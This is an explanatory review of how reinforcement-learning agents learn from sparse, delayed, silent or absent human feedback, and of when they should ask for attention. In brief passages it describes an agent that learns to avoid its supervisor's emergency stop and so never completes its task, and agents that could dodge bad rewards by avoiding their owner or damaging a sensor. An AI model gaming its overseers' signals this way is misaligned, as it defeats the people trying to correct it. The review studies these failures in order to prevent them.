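An agent's designer could avoid guessing what silence means by agreeing on a meaning with the trainer. Cederborg and colleagues tried this with their 26 Pac-Man volunteers. Everyone first judged two videos without instructions about silence. The researchers then told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same videos again, mirrored so that the volunteers wouldn't recognise them.

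| Instructions about silence | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 413 |
| "Silence means no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| "Silence means it could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

People gave less useful feedback when told that silence meant approval, but telling them it meant disapproval made almost no difference. Under the first instruction, they were also supposed to press "good" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so an agent that learned only from key presses would have received less praise for merely reasonable moves.

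The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. The agent learned best from the feedback people gave before hearing any instructions when it counted silence as "good". Counting silence as "good" also worked better than counting it as "bad" even when the volunteers had been told that silence meant disapproval.

Counting silence as "good" may have helped because people tend to mean approval when they say nothing, whatever their instructions. It may instead have helped by steering the agent towards a competent player's moves, since the experimenters had played the recorded games themselves and their moves were better than random. When Cederborg and colleagues marked every move in the videos as "good", without using any human feedback, the agent did significantly better than when they marked every move as "bad".

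This could happen even if silence were a sign of disapproval. Suppose 80% of the recorded moves are right, and a trainer stays silent after 20% of right moves and 30% of wrong ones. Silence lowers the probability that a move was right, but only from 0.80 to 0.73. An agent that starts by assuming a probability of 0.5, as Policy Shaping does, would still be better off counting the move as good. The Pac-Man result is compatible with the dog-training studies, in which silence more often followed mistakes. It is a reason to consider the agent's existing skill when interpreting silence, but only weak evidence of what people mean by it.

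### When speaking up takes effort

When a supervisor can take over the controls, their choice not to do so also gives the agent information. In the model in *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), the supervisor compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and intervenes with probability Φ(gap − c). The gap is the difference in value between the two actions, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ uses the normal distribution to convert gap − c into a probability.

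Suppose the robot is equally likely to match the supervisor's choice (a gap of 0) or do noticeably worse (a gap of 1), and the supervisor correctly predicts which. If intervening takes no effort (c = 0), the supervisor stays silent 50% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second. Silence then raises the probability that the robot matched the supervisor's choice from 0.5 to 0.76. If c = 2, the supervisor stays silent 98% and 84% of the time, and silence raises the probability only to 0.54. An inconvenient control therefore reduces the number of interventions and makes silence less informative.

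Korkmaz and Bıyık used the model to improve weak policies in four simulated tasks. After 15 attempts at each task, it had the best or joint best results in all four. The simulated supervisor used the same formula to decide when to intervene, so the experiment shows the benefit of a correct model of silence. Real supervisors may not judge each action separately. If they wait until progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues observed, several poor actions may pass before they object.

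An agent can also fail at its task by learning only to keep its supervisor silent. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor presses an emergency stop if it descends too quickly near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid the stop never landed, because it could do so by staying away from the ground. The paper's method also penalises departures from the agent's initial policy, which already contained some knowledge of landing. With this method, the spacecraft learned to land.

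### Is anyone looking?

All these interpretations assume that the trainer saw the action. Return to the trainer who stays silent after 70% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, but suppose they are watching only half the time. When they are away, they are silent after every action. Overall, silence follows 85% of right actions (half of 100% plus half of 70%) and 60% of wrong ones (half of 100% plus half of 20%):

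P(right | silence) = 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.60) = 0.59

If the agent knew when the trainer was watching, it could use 0.78 for silences during those times and stay at 0.5 for the rest. Otherwise, it has to treat every silence as the same weak evidence. Explicit signals don't have this problem, because the trainer has to be present to press a button.

Absences also tend to last, which makes long silences hard to interpret. Suppose the robot repeats one action and the trainer is equally likely to watch throughout or be away throughout. The probability that the action is right is 0.59 after one silence, 0.57 after three and 0.51 after ten, because a long silence is mostly a sign that the trainer is away. If the robot assumed the trainer was watching, it would put the probability at 0.98 after three silences. It would become just as confident in a wrong action if the trainer were away, and nobody would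 be there to correct it.

An agent that knows when someone is watching can also adjust its behavior. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, give the example of a household robot that knows one acceptable way to put away cups and is looking for a faster one. If it experiments while nobody is home, it may break glass before the owner returns.

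Attention-Modified Policy Shaping records which actions the trainer has seen in each state and which have received more "good" than "bad" signals. While the trainer watches, half of the time the agent tries an action the trainer hasn't yet seen in that state, and otherwise it chooses an approved one. When the trainer isn't watching, the agent chooses only approved actions. If no suitable action exists, it falls back on ordinary Policy Shaping. The algorithm uses the trainer's attention to collect explicit feedback on more actions, and doesn't treat silence as feedback.

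In simulation, a robot had to push a cup to a marked place at the edge of a table without knocking it off. An oracle responded to 90% of the robot's actions while watching and to none while away. Over 100 attempts, the new method, which chooses when to explore, earned 44% more total reward than ordinary Policy Shaping when the oracle watched 20 of the attempts, 26% more when it watched half of them, and 6% more when it watched them all. These results are averages over 100 runs.

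The trial with a real robot arm was inconclusive. Fourteen people took part, and the researchers excluded four because of robot or human error. Participants watched 14 of 20 attempts and spent the other six behind a curtain. The new method earned slightly more over these attempts, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation, the gap was larger but still not significant (p = 0.085).

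The researchers also told the robot when someone was watching, so the trial didn't test whether it could work this out itself. A camera may detect that a person is facing the robot, but not whether they are following what it does. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved a dangerous command while at the keyboard. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues extended the method in 2019 so that the robot could request attention, but a reply shows only that someone is present. The method also offers no protection in a state where the trainer has never approved anything, because the robot explores there as usual.

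Even an attentive trainer's habits can change. Loftin and colleagues compared the two halves of each session in their first volunteer study and found the same feedback pattern in both halves 85% of the time. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, as trainers began to punish mistakes they had earlier let pass. One participant at first rewarded every correct move and ignored mistakes, then began rewarding only some correct moves. Silence had reliably indicated a mistake, but now it was ambiguous. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's rates of silence stay constant throughout a session, so it would still interpret some of the later silences after correct moves as criticism.

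## How much does learning suffer when feedback is rare or stops early?

Suppose a trainer watches 30% of an agent's 1,000 actions and reacts to half of those. The trainer supplies 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 150 labels, a feedback rate of 15%. That is three times the rate Cobot, the chat-room program, received. Whether 150 labels are enough depends on how well the agent generalises, whether it also has a coded reward, and which states the labels cover.

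Suppose the cup-sorting robot distinguishes 100 states and can take four actions in each. If it stores a separate estimate for each of the 400 combinations and the labels fall on them at random, some combinations will get more than one label and only about 125 will get any, leaving about 275 with none. If it instead predicts the trainer's reaction from 20 features, as TAMER did in Tetris, it has more than seven labels for each weight, and every label also changes its predictions for states the trainer never saw.

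With a coded reward, the agent can also learn from the 850 actions that got no reaction. Feedback is rarely spread at random. People who supervise robots tend to step in when progress stalls, so their corrections cluster around the hardest states. These corrections are also noisy. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of them.

### A trainer who is late, often silent and soon gone

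In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa and colleagues programmed a simulated trainer with several human limits at once. It gives only "good" (+1) or "bad" (−1) as feedback, which arrives immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. It also skips some feedback at random and stops permanently at a set time. The agent isn't given the delay probabilities and treats all three delays as equally likely.

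The agent learns two separate models. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is a neural-network version of Q-learning, estimates action values, Q̂, from the coded reward. Deep TAMER estimates the trainer's reaction, Ĥ. The agent chooses the action with the highest total:

α_q × Q̂(s,a) + α_h × Ĥ(s,a)

Both weights start at 1, but the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. Suppose Q̂ is 0.2 for moving left and 0.3 for moving right, while Ĥ is 0.8 for left and −0.6 for right. At first, the totals are 1.0 and −0.3, so the agent follows the trainer and moves left. After 30,000 steps, α_h is about 0.05 and the totals are 0.24 and 0.27, so the agent follows its own experience and moves right.

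This schedule reduces α_h with every step, regardless of the agent's progress. An attempt at either of the study's two tasks could last up to 1,000 steps. After 30 attempts of that length, α_h is 0.05, but after 30 attempts of 100 steps each it is still 0.74. A lost agent takes more steps per attempt, so the trainer's influence fades fastest per attempt when the agent needs it most.

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with Deep TAMER, DQN alone, and DQN plus reward shaping, which adds each of the trainer's reactions to the coded reward. The first of their two tasks was a maze on an 8-by-8 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.01 per step. The agent saw either its own coordinates or only the eight squares around it. In the second task, Taxi, the agent had to collect and deliver a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid, so the right direction changed after the pickup.

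The maze experiments used a high and a low feedback rate, each with and without delay. More feedback made every algorithm that used it learn faster and reach higher rewards. At the low rate, Deep TAMER did particularly badly because it had nothing else to learn from, and DQN-TAMER did best. In another test, feedback stopped after 30 attempts. Deep TAMER then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the coded reward and beat the other three algorithms in both versions of the maze and in Taxi.

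Reward shaping, which assumed every reaction was immediate, beat plain DQN when feedback was prompt but only matched it when feedback was late. With these delays, only 30% of reactions are credited to the right action. If half of all moves are good and successive moves are unrelated, another 35% will be correct by luck, so even a perfect trainer's feedback will be correct for only 65% of the actions it is credited to. Arakawa and colleagues' maze results suggest that the delay cancelled the benefit of the feedback, though they describe the effect of ignoring delay as completely negative.

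They also trained a small robot car in a physical maze, using a camera to read the trainer's face. A happy expression counted as "good" and expressions such as anger or sadness as "bad". The car learned its way through the maze even though the software mistook good feedback for bad, or bad for good, about 15% of the time. However, this was a demonstration and not a controlled comparison.

The simulated trainer skips reactions regardless of whether the action was right, and it leaves regardless of how well the agent is doing. Real trainers are often silent after one kind of action more than another, and some leave because they are satisfied. The experiment therefore measures how much learning suffers when there are fewer reactions, but not when the reactions are a skewed sample.

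### Early, sporadic or late feedback

Rare feedback can help more than constant feedback if it is more accurate. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested four methods of adding feedback to Q-learning in Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When a simulated trainer commented on 1% of steps and was right 80% of the time, all four methods learned faster than Q-learning alone. When it commented on every step but was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing, all four did much worse than Q-learning alone, and one never settled on a policy.

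The amount of feedback needed also depends on the task. In a small version of Pac-Man, feedback with the same 80% accuracy made little difference when given on 1% of steps. When it was given on 10% of steps, an algorithm that switched between the four methods did clearly better.

Yu and colleagues compared giving most of the feedback early in Pac-Man training, spreading it evenly throughout, and giving most of it at the end. In the experiments with people, ten volunteers each trained an agent five times and gave feedback on about 1% of its steps. A run covered 30,000 games and took up to an hour and a half. The early schedule was clearly the best, and the researchers advise trainers to start giving feedback as soon as possible.

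The design favoured this result. The weight on human feedback fell steadily from 1 in the first game to almost 0 in the last, so late feedback could have little effect however good it was. Q-learning also needed roughly 30,000 games to master the task alone, so the agent had already learned much of it when the late feedback arrived. An agent without a coded reward may benefit far more from late feedback, because it has no other way to find the mistakes it still makes.

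### Spending a fixed budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how a teacher should use a limited number of pieces of advice. The teacher was a program that had already learned the task, and each piece of advice named the action the teacher would take. The student could learn from the coded reward throughout. The budget was 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car.

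Some of the teachers saved their advice for important states. Torrey and Taylor define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

If the cup robot is holding a red cup, and its best action is worth 0.9 and its worst is worth 0, the state has an importance of 0.9. If every action were worth the same, the importance would be 0 and advice would make no difference.

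| Schedule | When the teacher gives advice | Result in Pac-Man when teacher and student were alike |
|---|---|---|
| Early | In every state until the budget runs out | Helped students with a simple description of the game, but not significantly those with a better one |
| Importance | In important states | Slightly but consistently better than early advice |
| Predictive | In important states where it predicts a mistake | Better than importance alone |
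| Mistake correcting | In important states where the student has announced a wrong action | Best, or level with predictive advice |

In Mountain Car, the differences were smaller. Correcting mistakes and advising in important states still had a slight advantage. Predictive advice was no longer reliably better than early advice, because the teacher correctly predicted only about half of the student's actions.

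These results are consistent with the success of early feedback in Yu and colleagues' study. Even the slowest of the best schedules used all its Pac-Man advice within the first 100 of 1,000 games. Advice was most useful early in training, but not necessarily in the very first states.

A human trainer may not benefit as much from waiting, because the budget limits the number of pieces of advice, not the time spent watching. A teacher that advises in every state uses up 1,000 pieces of advice in 1,000 steps. One that waits to correct mistakes over 100 games of up to 2,000 steps each may have to watch as many as 200,000 steps to give the same amount of advice. The extra watching hardly matters for a program, but a person would have to stay attentive for up to 200 times as long.

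The programmed teachers also had exact numbers for the importance of each state. The researchers tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best one. People don't have such numbers and can't repeat the training ten times. The advice told the student what to do, so the results may not apply to a trainer who can only say "good" or "bad".

A teacher need not be better than its student. In Pac-Man, teachers with a poor description of the game helped students that had a better one and went on to outperform them. A teacher's consistency also seems to matter. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) found that how much a teacher's scores varied relative to their average was important for choosing a good teacher.

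### What can take over when the trainer leaves

After the trainer leaves, the agent can keep using a learned model of the trainer's judgement, switch to a coded reward, or combine the two. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compares eight ways of combining them in Mountain Car. The experiments used two frozen models of a trainer's judgement, learned with TAMER in earlier sessions. One came from a typical trainer and the other from the best of 19. A new agent then learned from the coded reward for 500 attempts with help from one of these models.

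The most effective combination added the predicted reaction, Ĥ, to the action value only when the agent chose an action, with a weight that shrank by 2% after each attempt. With either model, this agent collected the most reward over the 500 attempts, and by the end it performed better than the frozen model or the coded reward alone. An agent without a trainer's model still trailed most of the successful combinations after 1,000 attempts. DQN-TAMER later used the same kind of sum to choose actions.

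Changing what the agent learned from, or where it started, was less reliable. Agents that received the predicted reaction as an extra input did worse than agents with no trainer. Knox and Stone observed that the successful combinations mostly pushed the agent gently towards the trainer's choices and let that influence fade slowly.

The agent's starting estimates can undo this push. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1, so a good action might have a value of about −100. If the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for every action and follows the trainer's choice, its estimate for that action falls towards −100, and the untried actions, still at 0, look better. If the agent starts at −120 instead, its estimate for the trainer's choice rises towards −100 and stays above the others. Nearly all of the eight combinations worked better with the low starting values, and Torrey and Taylor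 chose low values for the same reason.

A learned model of the trainer can also fail in unfamiliar situations. The network in *CueLearner* made a walking robot less successful in an unfamiliar building. When the researchers replaced the network with an oracle and allowed equally large corrections, success rose to 93%. Corrections of that size could therefore have worked, but the network couldn't predict the right ones. GUIDE, which trains a copy of its trainer to continue giving feedback, faces the same risk whenever the agent reaches states the trainer never judged.

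Until the cup robot first drops a cup in the right bin, a coded reward for doing so can't help it choose between actions. The reward may also leave out something the trainer cared about. Suppose a trainer has taught the robot to set cups down gently, but the coded reward is 1 for any cup in the right bin, and flinging the cup saves one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, flinging is worth 1 and setting the cup down is worth 0.9. As the weight on the trainer's judgement fades, the robot will go back to flinging. Fading is therefore appropriate when feedback helps the agent earn the coded reward, but not when it covers something the reward omits.

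An alternative is to keep human feedback as a lasting correction to a rough coded reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested this with five volunteers and a simulated robot that had to open a window. The volunteers made 400 comparisons between pairs of clips, all during the first 200,000 steps. The agent learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with PEBBLE, which had no rough reward to start from. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their answers may not have been entirely their own judgement.

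### Minutes of attention on physical robots

Recent experiments on physical robots need little training time, largely because the robot starts with a policy that already works some of the time. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) first trained a robot arm to imitate 20 human demonstrations, then froze this policy and trained a second one to add a correction to each of its actions. A person watched and took over when the arm was about to fail.

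The robot learned from each takeover by copying the difference between the person's action and the one its frozen policy would have chosen. It also learned from penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, subtracted from the rewards for its last three actions before the takeover, starting with the most recent. A successful attempt earned 10, so the penalties could not outweigh success.

| Task | Success after 20 demonstrations | After 10 more minutes of training | After full training | After 100 demonstrations instead |
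|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Inserting a peg, hard | 28% | 64% | 96% | 60% |
| Fitting a lid | 44% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 100% | 92% |

Full training took 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others. The method produced a better policy but did not save much human time overall. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. If 20 demonstrations take a fifth as long, the new method needed a person for 26 to 57 minutes in total, including training.

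The penalties and the copying both helped. On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without copying, it reached only 20%. The arm acts seven times a second, so the penalties cover less than half a second and may miss the original mistake if the person waits longer than that before taking over.

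The coded reward alone was not enough. A similar method without human help, starting from 100 demonstrations, ended with a 4% success rate on the easy peg task and 0% on the rest. Another method combined human takeovers with the coded reward but learned the whole task instead of correcting a frozen policy. It fitted the lid in the required way in 84% of trials. In the other 16%, it pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts.

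A robot may get too few human corrections to learn from them alone. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, trained a wheeled robot with two arms on three tasks, such as sweeping up litter. Training took 25 to 40 minutes per task, with a person in control for less than 20% of the steps, or under eight minutes. Average success rose from 39% to 75% when the robot learned from both the corrections and a coded reward. When it only copied the corrections, success fell to 7%, because it fitted the few corrections too closely.

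Most of the improvement came from the robot's design rather than better use of human feedback. On two of the tasks, learning separate corrections for the wheels and the arms raised average success from 50% to 85%. The researchers then trained the robot to give the person's actions higher values than its own, which raised success to 92.5%, or three more successes in 40 trials. They trained each version only once, with the same operator, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

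*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) handed most of the interventions to a learned model that detects when a robot is exploring unproductively and steers it back to a more promising state. Across several tasks on physical robots, people intervened 57% less often than with the best earlier methods, and average success was 8.6% higher. But fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less watching. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, an operator had to supervise every run from start to finish, even though the robot controlled itself for more than 80% of the steps.

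## When should an agent ask for attention?

If a robot called its operator only when it needed help, the operator could do other work instead of watching every run. Each call would still interrupt that work, and the robot would learn nothing from some calls. A good rule for asking has to weigh what the agent can expect to learn from a query against the time and attention the query takes from the trainer. A language-model assistant faces the same trade-off when it could ask its user a clarifying question.

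### Putting a price on each query

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, set out a simple formal version of the problem, which they had first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward costs c, and the agent tries to maximise:

total reward − c × number of queries

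The agent receives the reward whether or not it makes a query to observe it. If it never queries, it avoids c but never learns which actions are good. A query is worth making if it is expected to improve later decisions by more than c.

Suppose the cup-sorting robot meets green cups for the first time. Only one bin is correct for them, each correctly sorted cup earns 1, and the robot believes the left bin is correct with probability 0.6. If it never asks, it puts every green cup on the left and expects to earn 0.6 per cup. If it asks to see the reward for the first cup, it learns which bin is correct and earns 0.4 more, on average, for each later cup. Asking therefore adds 8 if 20 more green cups are coming, and 1.6 if four are. If each query subtracts 2 from the robot's total reward, the robot should ask in the first case but not in the second, although it is equally uncertain in both.

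Uncertainty is also a poor guide when the answer can't affect a decision. If both bins were acceptable for green cups, the robot would gain nothing by asking which was better, even if it were completely unsure. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess. Every game passes through it, so knowing how much reward it brings can't change how anyone plays. In one of their test problems, a long corridor leads to a fork, and only the two states beyond the fork are worth querying. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, in which the fork comes at the start. Every later reward then matters for the first choice, so the agent should query everywhere.

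A query's value is hard to work out because one answer often isn't enough to change the agent's decision. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the left bin is right, and its trainer answers correctly 80% of the time. A single "bad" would lower its confidence only to 69%, so it would still choose left, and the query judged alone is worth nothing. But two "bad" answers would lower its confidence to 36%, and the robot would switch. The chance of two "bad" answers is 10%, and switching would then add 0.28 per cup. With 200 cups to come, a pair of queries is worth about 5.6, but an agent that values queries one at a time would never make the first one.

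Krueger and colleagues deal with this by estimating how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to look as good as the best. The agent keeps asking only while the total penalty for that many queries is less than a fixed multiple of the expected loss from committing to the current best option. They tested the rule on bandit problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly from the same few options. The rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked better across different query penalties.

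In a bandit problem, the best plan is to ask about rewards for a while and then stop for good. A query that isn't worth making now will be worth even less later, when the agent knows no more and has fewer choices left to improve. In a task with many states, however, the agent can learn where its actions lead without asking about rewards, so it may do best to explore first and save its queries for the states that turn out to matter.

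The penalty for each query also makes learning fundamentally harder. In an ordinary bandit problem, the worst-case loss from imperfect choices grows with the square root of the number of choices, n. When the agent incurs a penalty each time it sees a reward, the loss grows with n^(2/3). For 10,000 choices, that is about 464 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors. Confusing two almost equally good options loses little reward, but telling them apart takes many queries, and each one incurs the full penalty.

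Krueger and colleagues assume that answers arrive immediately and that every query carries the same penalty. But people take time to react, and each request probably burdens them more as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, testers who had already answered 50 or more were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command. A request can therefore make later answers less reliable, and a fixed penalty doesn't account for that.

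### When nobody is there to answer

An agent can't get an answer from an owner who is out. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by adding a second process, the monitor, to the ordinary task. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback or switching on a sensor. Together these determine whether the agent sees the task's reward. Monitor actions can also have their own reward, which is negative if the action takes up someone's time. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including the task rewards it never sees.

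A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as if the owner had seen it. The robot should not conclude that all actions are equally good when nobody is watching, or that it can avoid bad rewards by staying away from the owner or damaging a sensor.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which a button turns monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but receives a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off and earn a reward that the agent can't see. Monitoring is worth the penalty only while the agent still has something to learn from it.

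Some rewards may never be visible, for example if no supervisor ever works in the evening. An agent that is optimistic about anything it hasn't seen would keep trying to observe them forever. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about any reward that is still hidden after enough attempts. In their example, one path leads to gold and another to a snake. A third leads to either a snake or a treasure, but the agent can never see which. It learns to take the gold, which may mean missing the treasure.

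If the agent becomes cautious too early, it will give up on rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a separate part of the algorithm keeps sending it to look for them. The algorithm learned faster than the best earlier method on more than four dozen small test problems, and faster still when it knew in advance how the monitor worked. By the same logic, a robot that knows its trainer's timetable should learn faster.

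These algorithms store separate estimates for every state, which is impractical for a robot with a camera. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the separate estimates with learned functions, so an agent can apply what it learns in monitored states to unmonitored ones.

### Important moments and uncertain ones

Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, compared rules for asking in Pac-Man. Their set-up was much like Torrey and Taylor's, with a programmed teacher and limited advice, but they also counted the states the teacher had to examine.

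The best results came from a teacher that watched constantly and corrected mistakes in important states, where the gap between the best and worst action values is large. After 200 games with this teacher, students averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. But the teacher had to examine about 72,400 states. When only the student decided when to ask, the teacher examined at most about 6,400, and the student learned less.

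Amir and colleagues then divided the decision. The student chose when to ask for attention, and the teacher looked at the state and gave advice only if the state was important and the student was about to make a mistake. Once it had given advice, the teacher kept watching until the student no longer needed help. The researchers tried four rules for the student:

| When the student asked for attention | Learning | Attention needed |
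|---|---|---|
| The state seemed important | As good as with constant watching | About 64,700 states |
| At random, half of the time | Worse | More |
| Its action values were close together, a sign of uncertainty | Worse than asking at random | More than asking at random |
| The state was unfamiliar | Worse than asking at random | More than asking at random |

When action values are close, the student may not know what to do, or its choice may hardly matter. With no ghost nearby, Pac-Man can turn either way without much harm. When the student asked in such states, the teacher usually found nothing worth correcting, so the request wasted the teacher's attention. The student also failed to ask in many states where advice would have helped.

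This is evidence against only one simple measure of uncertainty. Amir and colleagues expect asking in important states to work less well in tasks where the agent can easily undo its mistakes, such as mapping a new area. They also trained some students without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts, and then put the pellets back. Asking in unfamiliar states did relatively better with these students, since those states were often near pellets, but asking in important states was still the best rule.

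With the shared approach, the teacher examined 11% fewer states than with constant watching, but gave advice for 140 games instead of 90. The student asked for attention at about half of its steps, so in practice a person would have to watch the whole time, and for longer. An agent needs some skill before it can tell which moments are important. When the student had practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, the saving grew to about 92,000 states, and teaching took only 10 games longer than with constant watching.

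### Asking where no action has approval

Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, tested a simpler rule with people. Their method, Active AMPS, extends the 2018 algorithm in which a robot explores more while its trainer is watching. The robot can now request attention, but only if two conditions hold:

1. No action in the present state has net approval, meaning more "good" than "bad" signals.
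2. At least a set number of actions have passed since the last request.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the first condition, but the paper's text and results match the version given here. The robot stops asking in a state once it has learned one acceptable action, even if it has no information about the others. The waiting period guarantees the trainer a break.

In simulation, the robot had to sort four cups, two of each colour, into two boxes and then announce that it had finished. It could request attention on at most one action in three, and an oracle gave the feedback. The researchers measured learning by the area under the learning curve, roughly the total reward over 100 attempts, and averaged it over 1,000 runs.

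| Method | Actions with attention | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Active AMPS | 18.7 | 8,881 |
| The same exploration, with attention at fixed intervals | 184.7 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary Policy Shaping, with attention at fixed intervals | 203.1 | 6,987 |
| Q-learning, without feedback | 0 | 5,738 |

Active AMPS learned 11% more by this measure than the fixed-interval version while using about a tenth of the attention. Extra feedback from a perfect oracle shouldn't make a robot worse, so part of the difference probably comes from exploration. Whenever it had attention, the fixed-interval robot kept trying new actions, even in states where it had already learned a good one, and the resulting mistakes reduced its reward.

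The oracle never made mistakes, which matters more for this rule than for most because one "good" is enough to end requests in a state. A trainer who approves a wrong action by accident may never be asked to correct it. The task was also small, with only 36 possible arrangements of two identical cups of each colour, each on the table or in one of two boxes. A robot that rarely meets the same state twice would almost never have an approved action for its current state, so it would ask on a fixed schedule, as often as the waiting period allowed.

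Twelve people then taught a physical robot the same task while copying lists of words by hand at another table. Each person tried three arrangements in varying order. The robot took 12 actions in each arrangement, and each action took a little over a minute.

| Who chose when to give feedback | Actions with feedback, out of 12 | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, using Active AMPS | 3.0 | 136 |
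| A fixed schedule | 4.0 | 120 |
| The participant | 5.83 | 77 |

All the differences in the table were statistically significant. People who chose when to give feedback gave almost twice as much as the robot requested, but copied little more than half as many words. About three quarters of the improvement in copying came from following any schedule at all, and the rest came from the robot's better timing. The researchers had trained the robot beforehand until Active AMPS was asking less often. In an untrained robot, it would have asked about as often as the fixed schedule.

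The trial provides little evidence about learning. When each robot's training continued in simulation, the three arrangements produced almost identical results, with areas of 761.8, 761.0 and 761.4. Twelve actions were probably too few for a difference to emerge. Participants did not find the robot significantly less annoying when it asked less often.

### Asking when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes a rule called SPARQ, under which the agent asks when progress stalls, which is also when human supervisors tend to step in. The agent tracks a measure of progress, such as its distance from the goal. It asks if progress has worsened by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided it has query budget left and a set period has passed since its last query.

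The SPARQ experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. A program took the person's place and supplied the action for the robot to take. The last column below shows the total reward minus 0.05 per query.

| When the agent asked | Success rate | Share of budget used | Reward after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
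| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ matched constant querying with half the queries, but so did asking at random, with slightly fewer queries and more reward at the end. Even constant querying came out ahead after the penalty for queries was subtracted, so the penalty was too small in this test for saving queries to matter. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was simple enough for almost any query to help. They argue that SPARQ spreads its queries more evenly, which could be less tiring for a person, but the test involved no people.

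SPARQ can also keep asking after there is nothing left to learn, because a robot that has mastered its task stops improving too. The researchers suggest turning off queries once the success rate is high enough. That would help in this task, where the program can measure success, but less in a task where only the trainer can judge it.

### The cost of changing hands

Taking over a robot involves more than performing the right actions. A supervisor has to leave other work, get to the controls and understand what is going on. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include this in their measure of the supervisor's burden:

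burden = L × C + D

C is the number of times control changes hands, in either direction, and D is the number of actions the supervisor performs. L is the time one change of control takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 changes of control and 20 actions. Two interventions of ten actions each also involve 20 actions, but only four changes of control. If L is 5, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second.

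LazyDAgger builds on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which a robot learns by copying what a supervisor would do in the states the robot reaches. An earlier variant, SafeDAgger, hands control to the supervisor when the predicted difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's exceeds a threshold, and returns it to the robot as soon as the prediction drops below that threshold. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. To reduce this switching, LazyDAgger uses a lower threshold for returning control to the robot. During an intervention, it also measures the difference directly by comparing the supervisor's actions with those the robot would have chosen.

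In three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger reduced changes of control by 46% to 79%. But its interventions were longer, so it sometimes required more supervisor actions. In two of the tasks, it reduced the total burden only if a change of control took longer than 4.3 actions in one task and 7.6 in the other.

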